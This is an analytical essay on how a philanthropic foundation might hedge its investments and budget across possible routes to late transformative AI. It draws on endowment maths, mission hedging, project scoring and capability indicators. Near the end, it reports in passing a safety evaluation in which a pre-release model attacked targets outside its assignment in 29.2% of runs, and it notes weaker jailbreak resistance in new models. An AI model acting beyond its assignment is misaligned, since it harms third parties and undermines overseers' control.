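An endowment may own more AI shares than its managers realise, because a fund that tracks the whole American market holds many of them. Other shares would probably fall in a crash too. If an endowment has 20% in AI shares that fall by 60%, 50% in other shares that fall by 25% and 30% in safe bonds that hold their value, it loses 24.5%, about twice the 12% it loses from AI shares alone.

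A lasting investment loss does more damage to longer projects. An endowment of $100 million that earns 4% a year above inflation can pay out $5 million a year for about 41 years. A lasting 12% loss would shorten that to 31 years, and a 48% loss to just under 14. If the larger loss came in 2028, the money would run out around 2042. To keep paying until 2047, the endowment would have to cut its grants immediately to about $4 million a year. A funder that planned to spend everything by 2030 would have less to worry about after the first year or two.

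A funder's beliefs about AI matter as well as its assets. Coefficient Giving expects transformative AI, if people handle it safely, to make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid, which is a secondary reason why it and Good Ventures are spending faster now. If AI arrived late, the need would remain in the 2040s but some of the money would already have been spent, even if share prices had never fallen. For the foundation's health project, a large grant in 2027 is therefore weak evidence that the same funder will pay for staff in 2037.

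### What each route does to AI shares

AI companies' shares don't all move together. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. On Monday morning, Nvidia fell more than 3% and an index of chip companies fell almost 6%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6% (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

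The analyst Gil Luria said that if progress slowed, cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they had. Chipmakers would then lose orders. Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic, doubted that spending would fall, because Meta and others could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Oil prices and bond yields were also rising that morning, which may explain part of the falls in chip shares. They explain the rises in share prices less easily, while Luria's account fits both, though the evidence is only one morning's trading.

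The table extends his reasoning to the six routes. The entries are judgements about direction and leave out size:

| Route | Chipmakers | Large cloud companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Fall as customers stop expanding | May rise as building costs drop | Fall if buyers had paid for a transformation |
| Shortage | Makers of scarce parts rise | Gain from the data centres they already own | Pay more for compute |
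| Crash | Fall hard | Fall, but have other income | Weakest may fail |
| Pause or compute cap | Fall if the cap covers new chips or demand for them drops | Similar to a plateau | Fall at once, though existing models still earn money |
| War over Taiwan | Companies that depend on TSMC collapse | Fall with the economy | Fall, with little new compute |
| Civilizational setback | Markets may close | Markets may close | Markets may close |

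Donors who own shares in AI developers and chipmakers would therefore lose money on most of the routes, including the plateau, which has the largest weight in the running example. Good Ventures might do better on a plateau than Anthropic's founders, if most of its wealth is still in Meta. The main exception is a shortage, which could make the owners of memory factories very rich, although few of them have made large pledges to charity.

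### Mission hedging

A funder can choose investments based partly on when it will need the money most. Brigitte Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) that a foundation fighting pollution might do best to own shares in polluters, because the shares pay most when pollution is growing and grants to fight it are most useful. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. The argument assumes that owning the shares does little to help the companies pollute.

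Suppose early and late arrival of transformative AI are equally likely. In the early world, $100 million of AI shares grows to $200 million, and in the late world it shrinks to $40 million, while $100 million of bonds keeps its value in both. A funder worried about early AI thinks a dollar does three times as much good in the early world. For that funder, the AI shares are worth 0.5 × 200 × 3 + 0.5 × 40 × 1 = 320, and the bonds are worth 200.

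A funder of long-horizon work, who thinks a dollar does three times as much good in the late world, gets 160 from the AI shares and 200 from the bonds. On these invented numbers, that funder should sell the AI shares even though they have the higher average return ($120 million against $100 million), while the funder worried about early AI should keep them.

Effective altruists have argued about how far to take this. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, pointed out that someone hedging this way wants an asset whose price follows the amount of a harm, while share prices follow profits. Chip shares could rise because chips are scarce, which would slow AI down, so a funder who bought them as a hedge against early AI could profit when AI is being delayed. Money might also arrive too late. If transformative AI came within two years of a boom in share prices, a safety funder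 might not have time to use the gains to train anyone.

The most important objection seems to be that many other people are already making the same bet. Anthropic's founders and staff will be richest if AI advances quickly, and many of them care about AI safety. An extra dollar for safety work may therefore do less good in the early world than a funder would expect from its own budget alone. In late worlds that begin with a crash, those donors would have little to give, and an extra dollar would do more. This weakens the advice to hold AI shares for a funder worried about early AI, and strengthens the advice to sell them for a funder of long-horizon work. The foundation in the running example has two long-horizon projects and one that is partly about AI arriving sooner, so it has good reason to keep a smaller proportion of its portfolio in AI shares than the market as a whole does.

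### Reasons not to sell

The most common objection to selling is tax. An American who sells shares at a large profit pays up to 23.8% of the gain in federal tax, and a Californian can pay another 13.3%. An early employee in California whose shares cost almost nothing might keep 63 cents of each dollar from the sale. Donors can avoid this tax by giving the shares to a charity or to a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. The fund can sell the shares without paying the tax and buy something safer. The donor can't take the money back, so this suits people who have already decided to give.

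Lock-ups prevent donors from selling their shares for now, and usually from hedging too, but other funders can compensate. Coefficient Giving argues that funders who have cash now should spend sooner, because funders whose wealth is tied up will spend later. The foundation could instead save more, in case the later money doesn't arrive. Both plans are reasonable, and the choice between them depends mainly on how likely that is. Coefficient Giving thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

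Founders may also want to keep their shares for the voting rights. Someone who thinks their influence makes an AI company safer could reasonably value it above diversification. But holding the shares creates a conflict of interest for anyone who also funds the company's critics. Tuna and Moskovitz tried to limit that conflict with their non-profit vehicle.

The last objection is that selling would so far have meant missing large gains. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its large Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. At the 2026 offer price, the stake would have been worth more than $35 billion.

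Past gains don't show that the share price will rise again, and a funder doesn't have to sell everything. One that sold half its Anthropic shares in March 2025 and kept the cash would have had nearly eight times its original money at the offer price, compared with almost fifteen times for one that sold nothing. If the company had failed, the first funder would still have had the cash from the shares it sold.

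## Choosing long-horizon investments across the routes

Selling AI shares would protect the foundation's money, but it would still have to divide that money among food resilience, health systems and AI safety training. The usual way is to picture 2047 as today's world plus twenty years and ask what each project would achieve there. The case for doing it differently has five steps:

1. Many benefits of a long-horizon investment count only if transformative AI has not come first.
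2. Such an investment therefore earns most of its value in worlds where AI arrives late.
3. A late arrival is evidence about what delayed AI. Plateaus, wars and long treaties are all more common among late worlds than among possible futures in general.
4. Whatever delayed AI also changes how much people need the investment, who else will pay for it, and how easily it can succeed.
5. A planner should therefore value the investment in the likely late worlds, weighting each by its likelihood, and not in today's world extended.

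The first step holds for only some projects. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* separates fast projects, such as supplying pain relief, from slow ones, such as schooling that raises a person's income for decades. If AGI were a year away and wiped out all later benefits, only fast projects would be worth funding. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, says that research on health infrastructure in a poor country would probably be useless if AI changed everything next year, but could still be extremely effective if the change took twenty years. A reader added that bed nets last only about three years, so the arrival date hardly affects their value.

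### The late worlds side by side

The first table describes each late world by the five conditions.

| Route | Money | AI tools | Great powers | War and disease | Trust in AI warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slightly more, though AI investors may lose | Cheap and everywhere | Less urgent rivalry over AI | Much as now, with more hacking early on | Low |
| Shortage | More, mostly for owners of scarce chips, power and sites | Older abilities cheap, newest rationed | Rivalry over chips and electricity | Much as now | Somewhat lower |
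| Crash | Less until at least the mid-2030s | Cheap, but suppliers disappear | Could improve or worsen | Much as now, with thinner defences | Very low |
| Pause or compute cap | Much as on a plateau | General tools improve little, specialised ones improve | Unusually good while the treaty lasts | Less danger of great-power war | High at first, then fading |
| War over Taiwan | Scarce, with armies first in line | Compute expensive | Hostile | Higher for decades | Could rise or fall |
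| Civilizational setback | Scarce and sometimes useless | Models survive but few machines run them | Depends on the cause | Highest | High only if AI is to blame |

The rows differ too much for one description to cover them all. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how the best strategy depends on when AI arrives, describes a world in which AI research becomes fully automated only by 2045. In that world, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI has long been part of the economy, and AI safety researchers have had twenty more years to build up knowledge and money. This description fits the plateau row well but the setback row badly.

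### Scoring the three projects

In the second table, a score of 1 means a dollar spent on a project does as much good as it would in an extension of today's world. The weights come from the earlier estimate of how likely each route is to be the reason transformative AI arrives late. The scores and weights are illustrative.

| Route and weight | Food resilience | Health systems | AI safety training |
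|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau, 45% | 1: the danger to harvests is unchanged | 1: AI helps with diagnosis, but clinics still need staff | 0.8: more time for research, but fewer employers |
| Shortage, 17.5% | 1: the danger to harvests is unchanged | 1: AI's help arrives later | 1: AI keeps improving, so the work stays relevant |
| Crash, 7.5% | 1: smaller public grain stocks, but less money for pilot plants | 1.5: other donors withdraw | 0.5: warnings lose credibility and AI companies cut jobs |
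| Pause or compute cap, 15% | 1: shared reserves become possible, but war is less likely | 1: diagnostic tools keep improving | 3: governments need inspectors and safety researchers at once |
| War over Taiwan, 7.5% | 3: trade breaks down and nuclear war is likelier | 1.2: aid falls, but supplies are hard to get | 0.8: much of the work is secret or military |
| Civilizational setback, 7.5% | 10: the danger the project prepares for may have come | 0.5: need is greater, but many clinics stop working | 0.2: little advanced AI to work on |
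| Weighted value | 1.825 | 1.015 | 1.098 |

Four routes with a total weight of 85% score 1 for food resilience, so its sum is 0.85 × 1 + 0.075 × 3 + 0.075 × 10 = 1.825. A planner who used only the scores for today's world extended would therefore undervalue the food project by almost half, but would value the health project almost correctly.

The score of 10 comes from treating the food project as insurance. Suppose an ordinary twenty-year period has a 5% chance of a war or eruption that ruins harvests. Nearly all of the project's value in such a period comes from that 5%, so it would be worth about twenty times as much in a world where the disaster happened. Halving that to 10 allows for pandemics, which don't damage crops, and for stores that burn or that nobody can reach.

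Few other things a foundation could fund would matter as much after a nuclear war. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates how a war would change skin-cancer deaths over the following century. For the largest war it considers, accounting for how few people would survive the famine shrinks the estimated change by 94%, to about 1,100 deaths.

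It is less certain whether the project could deliver. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues) found that resilient foods, which people can still produce when sunlight fails, could feed the world through a nuclear winter if countries kept trading. But trade might be one of the first things to break down. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled the food trade network and found that it copes with small shocks but not large ones. After a sudden loss of sunlight, many countries would lose between half and all of their food imports.

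Building up production also takes time. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a world where farming stops completely and predicts that even the United States, which stores more food than most large countries, would struggle to scale up alternatives before its stocks ran out. It suggests larger stocks as one of the most important remedies, because they would give factories longer to start producing. The foundation's project would deserve its 10 only if, besides research, it paid for grain stores and for pilot plants in several countries.

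A war over Taiwan scores 3. The doubling of nuclear risk that specialists expect from an invasion would by itself give a score of about 2, and the rest is for lost trade. Smaller conflicts are already disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea and the Black Sea. A basic diet in Sudan cost almost 40% more in September 2026 than in February, partly because of fuel prices, according to a World Food Programme explainer carried by allAfrica. The agency was paying 20% more for shipping, and farmers short of fertiliser faced smaller harvests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Making of a Global Hunger Crisis* warned in November that a record El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, could make this worse. A project designed for ruined harvests would help less with expensive fertiliser, so one extra point seems enough.

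Health systems score 1.5 after a crash because other funders would leave gaps, as they did in 2025, when donor governments cut foreign aid. GiveWell reported that governments in poor countries were trying to maintain vital services by working more efficiently, but could not make up for cuts of that size. It expected the worst effects on health to come in later years. After a setback, health needs would grow, but the foundation would have fewer working clinics to meet them. If needs doubled and only a quarter of the clinics still worked, the score would be 0.5.

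The training project's 3 under a pause is based on the assumption that governments could not train inspectors quickly enough once a treaty was in force. How many inspectors they needed later would depend on what happened to the treaty. In Wiblin (2026), Ord says that a long ban on superintelligence might come to seem normal and get easier to keep, or might end in a race. Inspectors would be useful either way, but in a race a government would also want people who could test the new systems quickly.

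The Forethought note gives another reason to train some of these people in China, or at least to train people who can work with Chinese researchers. Building up AI safety work there would take a long time, and Chinese developers are more likely to matter most if transformative AI arrives late. The note also rates outreach to students much more highly if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives in 2027.

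### From scores to a budget

Each score measures a project's value relative to its own value in an ordinary extension of today's world, so the scores alone can't show which project is best. If a dollar spent on health systems did twice as much good in that ordinary world as a dollar spent on food, health would come out ahead, at 2.03 against 1.825. Food comes out ahead only if health does less than about 1.8 times as much good per dollar in the ordinary world.

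Returns also fall as a project grows, since people learn more from the first pilot plant than from the tenth. Suppose the three projects are equally good in the ordinary world, and each 1% added to a project's budget always adds the same amount of good. The money is then best divided in proportion to the scores, with 46% for food, 26% for health and 28% for training. Without the correction for late worlds, each project would get a third. If health did twice as much good per dollar in the ordinary world, it would get 41% and food 37%.

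These shares depend on the weights, and most of all on the weight of a setback. Moving half of the setback weight to the plateau cuts food resilience from 1.825 to 1.49:

| Change to the weights | Food resilience | Health systems | AI safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Half of the setback weight moves to the plateau | 1.49 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Half of the pause weight moves to the plateau | 1.83 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
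| Late arrival is 70% likely, with the extra 30 points from plateaus | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| A Taiwan war makes AI late 75% of the time, not 20% | 2.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In the second row, the food project's share of the budget falls only from 46% to 41%, so the foundation could be badly wrong about setbacks and still divide its money sensibly. The training project is more sensitive to the estimates, because its advantage over the ordinary world disappears if a pause is only half as likely as assumed to be the reason for delay.

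Another reason a cautious foundation might drop the training project is that it would be worth only a fifth of its ordinary value after a setback. The summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, as a common mistake. Ord also thinks people and organisations should specialise within a shared portfolio. A foundation can accept projects that fail on some routes if other funders cover those routes.

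### Ord's simpler calculation

Ord's calculation doesn't take the routes into account. In his essay for Forethought, he works out whether it is still worth writing a book when AI might transform the world before anyone reads it. He allows five years to plan, write and publish the book and for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that worry too much weight.

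Toby Ord's list of work that pays off slowly includes founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research or a PhD, changing careers, rising through a large organisation or government, and training students in AI safety or governance. He guesses that if someone's best option before allowing for AI's arrival takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for it. His own example is Giving What We Can, which he founded with William MacAskill in 2009. It now has more than 10,000 members who have promised to give part of their income.

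The same calculation gives a much bigger discount for a twenty-year project. The foundation thinks AI has a 40% chance of arriving late, so a project that paid off only at the end of 2045 would keep 40% of its value. Multiplying by the scores gives fuller estimates of 0.73 for food resilience, 0.41 for health systems and 0.44 for training, whereas Ord's method would rate all three at 0.40. His shortcut is fine for a book, because five years leaves less time for a war or a treaty to change what readers need. Over twenty years, it misses nearly half of the food project's value.

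Ord expects the world to change, so he advises people planning for a late arrival to be less keen on approaches that fit only today's circumstances, and less willing to make claims that would discredit them if AI took a long time. For the training project, that means teaching how to test an unfamiliar system before teaching the quirks of current models, and describing dangers without predicting when they will occur.

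He also points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes immediate work on them more valuable. He thinks this matters more in some cases than the risk of finishing too late. It is a reason to prioritize hiring working researchers today over training people who will start in ten years. The scores for the training project don't include this consideration.

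### How far the argument reaches

Most late worlds might be ordinary plateaus. The correction would then be too small to matter for health systems, whose score would be close to 1 under any of the weights above. It would still matter for food resilience, whose score equals 1 plus twice the war weight plus nine times the setback weight. If those two weights were equal, each would have to fall below about 0.9% for the food score to drop under 1.1.

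For training, the arrival date probably matters more than the route. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) models a funder of work on AI risk who is nearly certain of one arrival date and then learns that another is right. Changing its spending plan improved the results by 40% when AI came sooner than the funder had believed, and by 20% when it came later. The routes add only about 10% to the value of the training project. These figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a safety funder should focus its forecasting effort on the arrival date.

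The scores are guesses, and similar guesses elsewhere have been very uncertain. *Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food*, a quick evaluation of pilot projects for resilient foods, estimated that they would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point cut in the risk of an existential catastrophe. Its 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. In the Forethought note, two people separately estimated how good the future would be if AI arrived in 2027, 2035 or 2045 without taking over. One person's figures were about three to five times as high as the other's, but both put 2035 first. They call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have ranked the dates differently.

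The best defence is to check how wrong a score has to be before it changes the decision. If the food project's setback score were 5 instead of 10, its total would be 1.45, and it would still deserve the largest share of the budget if the three projects were equally good to begin with. The assumption that they were equally good is a riskier guess than the setback score. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* compares two of the foundation's projects, resilient foods and AGI safety. In one version of its model, which uses a survey of researchers, resilient foods are more cost-effective with about 84% confidence, even for the hundred-millionth dollar.

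Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues reached a weaker result for preparing to live without industry in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They were 50–88% confident that the roughly $40 million they proposed would do more good there than in AGI safety, but still thought AGI safety deserved more money in total. Several of them work for ALLFED, which promotes such preparation, so a funder should want an outside estimate before relying on theirs.

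Opposite effects can also cancel out. Rethink Priorities argues that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may balance and leave the existing plan as the best bet. For health systems, the gains after a crash or a war almost exactly offset the loss after a setback. For training, the effects cancel only partly, because a gain of 0.30 from the pause outweighs losses of 0.20 from the other routes. For food resilience, nothing cancels, because no route makes it less valuable than in the ordinary world. A project whose average comes out at 1 may still need to be built differently. Clinics, for example, should use offline software in case of a war and local stores in case trade stops.

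A more serious problem is that some benefits survive transformative AI. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued in 2022 that GiveWell should raise its discount rate for future benefits, then 4% a year, to reflect the chance of transformative AI. A 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2045 is equivalent to a chance of about 4.7% each year. Adding that to the 4% would cut the present value of a dollar of benefit received in nineteen years from 47 cents to about 20. But a reader replied that a life saved now might be worth more if AI later made lives longer and better, and that the poorest countries might feel AI's effects only years after everyone else.

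The foundation's sum changes a good deal if it counts what each project would do when AI arrived by 2045. Suppose the food project then keeps a fifth of its ordinary value, since a famine might come first. Health systems keep half, because the people they treat stay alive. Training keeps all of it, because graduates would be working on the very systems that arrived. With a 60% chance of such an arrival, the totals are:

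| Project | Value from late worlds | Value from earlier arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food resilience | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Health systems | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| AI safety training | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.04 |

These figures are also invented, but their order is informative. Training gets the largest share of the budget, at 40%, and food gets 33%. The argument about late worlds therefore applies best to food resilience, since most of its value comes from those worlds. It applies less well to health and least to training, since most of training's value comes from worlds where AI arrives sooner.

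The foundation could also choose work that would be useful either way. Mousa, who funds preparation for such changes at Coefficient Giving, notes that AI may speed up drug design far more than clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing. Trial sites in poor countries, competent medicines regulators and health data on neglected populations all take years to build. They would be useful if AI progress plateaued at good drug-design software, and more useful still if AI produced many new treatments.

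A funder that can move its money doesn't have to guess the route in advance. GiveWell quickly redirected some of its grants after the 2025 aid cuts, spending nearly $50 million of an expected total of about $350 million on its response. Health money is easy to move, and so are trained people, who can take jobs in hospital computer security when AI laboratories stop hiring. But waiting can do harm. Rethink Priorities warns that a field that pauses its work loses people and expertise, and may have nobody left who can restart it.

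Food resilience is the hardest investment to postpone, because food stores have to exist before a war starts. The foundation could reasonably commit most of the food budget in the first few years and release the health and training budgets in stages.

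## Telling which route the world is on

Releasing the health and training budgets in stages helps only if the foundation can tell, between stages, which route the world is on. Some signs build up over years, while others would give only a few days' warning.

### A 2025 list of signs, graded

In early 2025, Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could argue for. By AGI he meant AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. His *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists signs that would distinguish the two paths. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The grades below are judgements.

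| Sign of a fast path | What had happened by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models reach superhuman scores on very hard tests | Perfect scores on research-level mathematics problems | Met |
| Agents work for hours on real tasks | Days in some software projects | Met in software |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | It did, though growth may peak in 2027 | Met so far |
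| Skills carry over to work without clear right answers | Some progress, mostly from training on that work directly | Partly met |
| AI finds what it needs in a company's own files | Often, but not dependably | Partly met |
| Firms beyond the early enthusiasts adopt AI | 22% of US firms in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier | Partly met |
| Models make fewer silly mistakes and resist trickery | They still guess often, and resistance slipped in the newest models | Not met |
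| A larger model brings a broad leap, preferably by the end of 2025 | GPT-4.5 was larger but scored below smaller rivals | Not met |
| A breakthrough as big as reasoning models comes every year | No clear example by early 2026 | Not met |

Mathematics improved fastest. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of model scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, as solving 20% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. By mid-November 2026 the best model solved all of them. Software agents also went far beyond what Newman's slow path allowed. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic claims that its Claude Fable 5.2 model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. This is the company's own account of one experiment, in a field where programs are easy to check.

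Reliability improved much less. When GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, lacks the answer to a factual question, it guesses 59% of the time at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI also found that its new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safeguards) and fixed only part of the problem, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

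Newman wrote that slow, unreliable progress on several signs would be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. But some predictions in his slow path have also been wrong, such as that tasks taking people more than a few hours would be especially hard for AI. Actual progress lies between his two paths, and a planner would see the same thing early in a plateau or a few years before a transformation.

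He thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted outsiders would see it. The list also leaves out wars and deliberate pauses, so a planner needs other signs for those.

### Current readings of AI's abilities

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year.

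Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year since GPT-5. By 15 November the best score was 173, 20 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led a year earlier with 153. This gain suggests that progress sped up, though the index is too noisy to be sure.

Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in Epoch's early September table and 152 in mid-November, although the model hadn't changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a new statistical method. Planners should therefore compare scores published on the same day, as the 20-point figure does.

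Scores on the tests are also approaching the maximum. If every leading model gets nearly full marks, the index can't distinguish between them well, and it could flatten while AI keeps improving. A planner who sees it level off in 2028 should check the individual tests before concluding that AI has plateaued.

METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete already have this problem, because METR has too few tasks that the newest models often fail. In May 2026, it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

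When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's task length. If that relationship held, task length would double about every four months when the index rose 14 points a year. Nobody can check whether the index and task length still rise together at the top of the range. Long tasks can also be expensive. 80,000 Hours estimated in January 2026 that some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

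Tests of hacking ability show fast progress too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in May 2026 that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend on cyber tasks. In September, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber, a version for approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

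OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score, five points more than GPT-6 Astra and second to Fable 5.2's 65. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's cost as $4.00 a task, down from $6.24. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at $1.01 a task. On the programming index, GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve and Sol fell by three points.

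On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the testers' standard software and 100% with software that manages its memory in a way suited to OpenAI's models. Planners can compare scores from different years only if the models were tested with the same software.

A model with high scores may still not work as well as a good employee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are tied for first on Epoch AI's index, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for its employees.

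### How forecasts swung

At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. Within a year they had moved the date to November 2033. Developers had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier work, such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also realised that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Developers couldn't repeat that gain cheaply, because the world didn't have enough chips.

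*AI 2027* moved its dates later by one to two years. It had left out the fact that each improvement to AI makes the next one harder to find, so developers need some help from AI just to keep up their old pace.

Then, on the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and both companies said the models had helped to build themselves. A Google engineer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had taken an hour to prototype a system her team had explored for a year. Experts began moving their dates earlier again. 80,000 Hours, which had published an explanation of the gloom weeks before, added an update. It thinks both swings probably overshot, and that AI may simply have become useful enough for many people to start paying for it.

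Epoch AI's scores changed much less than forecasters' mood did. Between June and December 2025, the best score rose at about 15 points a year while forecasters became more pessimistic. The two February releases that reversed their mood raised the best score by only 1.2 points.

Each score also has a margin of error of about three points either way, nearly as much as the best score gains in a normal quarter. If growth halved to 7 points a year, the best model would be less than 2 points below trend after three months and 7 points below after a year. The foundation should therefore wait for about a year of data before it changes its estimate of a plateau, because changes made after every major release would mostly be reactions to noise.

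### Signs that separate the routes

Capability scores alone can't identify a route, because progress slows on all of them. Planners have to look at several measures together:

| Route | Capability scores | World's AI compute | Rent for an existing chip | AI companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Flatten first | Keeps growing for a while | Falls faster once buyers stop expanding | Grows slowly |
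| Shortage | Slow with compute | Slows | Holds steady or rises | Grows as fast as supply allows |
| Crash | Slow a year or more later | Slows once unfinished sites open | Falls sharply | Flat or falling |
| Pause or compute cap | Flatten near the legal limit | Depends on the treaty | Rises if the treaty stops new chips | Continues from existing models |
| War over Taiwan | Slow | Almost stops growing | Jumps | Falls with the economy |
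| Civilizational setback | Stop rising | May shrink | No working market | Collapses |

If compute keeps growing quickly while scores flatten for a year or more, the most likely explanation is a plateau. If both slow together, the cause could be a shortage or a crash, and chip rental prices help show which.

Companies that own AI chips rent them out by the hour. Even with steady demand, the rent for an older chip falls each year because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as in the running example, rent for the same chip should drop by about 29% a year. A steeper fall suggests weak demand, as in a crash, while a steady or rising rent suggests a shortage. Averaging rents over several months helps because a new generation of chips can push them down suddenly.

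Revenue helps distinguish a plateau from a crash. On a plateau, customers keep paying for tools that work, even if investors lose money. Industry-wide revenue is a better guide than one company's revenue, because customers who leave one developer often go to another.

A compute cap would be easy to see, because governments would have to announce it and let inspectors in. Talks like those between the United States and China can go on for decades without producing a cap, so the foundation has no reason yet to raise its estimate for this route.

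Planners can watch shipping for signs of trouble around Taiwan. Insurers charge shipowners extra to enter dangerous waters and can raise the price within days. A short military exercise might also raise it, so a planner should check whether the increase lasts and whether ships start avoiding Taiwan's ports. Gas tankers are the most important ships to watch, because energy is Taiwan's weakest point in a blockade.

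These signs might give the foundation enough time to move medicines and spare parts closer to its clinics, but not to build grain stores. The share of advanced chips made and packaged outside Taiwan changes more slowly. It helps estimate how much a war would delay AI, but not how likely a war is.

### Updating on the autumn of 2026

The foundation initially put the chance of late arrival at 40%, and then AI shares fell heavily. It needs to judge how much more likely such a fall would be in a late world than in any other. Suppose the chance of a fall is 50% in late worlds, where more investors are likely to be disappointed, and 35% in the rest, because booms often include large falls even when the technology succeeds. All figures in this example are illustrative.

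Out of 100 possible worlds, transformative AI arrives late in 40, and 20 of those have the fall. Of the other 60, 21 have it. So 20 of the 41 worlds with the fall, or 49%, are late. If the chance of the fall were 45% in late worlds and 40% in the others, instead of 50% and 35%, that share would be 43%.

The fall is much weaker evidence about which route the world is on. A plateau could cause one, because investors had paid for faster progress, and so could a shortage that made data centres expensive and slow to build. So could politics, if voters elected people who wanted to limit AI. Suppose a fall is equally likely on all three routes, more likely on the crash route, and no more likely on the war and setback routes than in worlds where AI isn't late:

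| Route | Weight before | Chance of the fall | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Shortage | 17.5% | 50% | 17.5% |
| Pause or compute cap | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| Crash | 7.5% | 80% | 12% |
| War over Taiwan | 7.5% | 35% | 5.25% |
| Civilizational setback | 7.5% | 35% | 5.25% |

The three largest weights don't change. With the new weights and unchanged project scores, the food project's share of the budget falls from 46% to 42%. That drop is too small to justify cancelling anything, especially since a fall in share prices doesn't make a famine less likely.

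Forecasters can easily count the same evidence more than once. On 4 December AI shares dropped partly because of a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Someone who treated November's fall, the revenue report and the December drop as three separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, would raise their estimate of the chance of late arrival to 66%.

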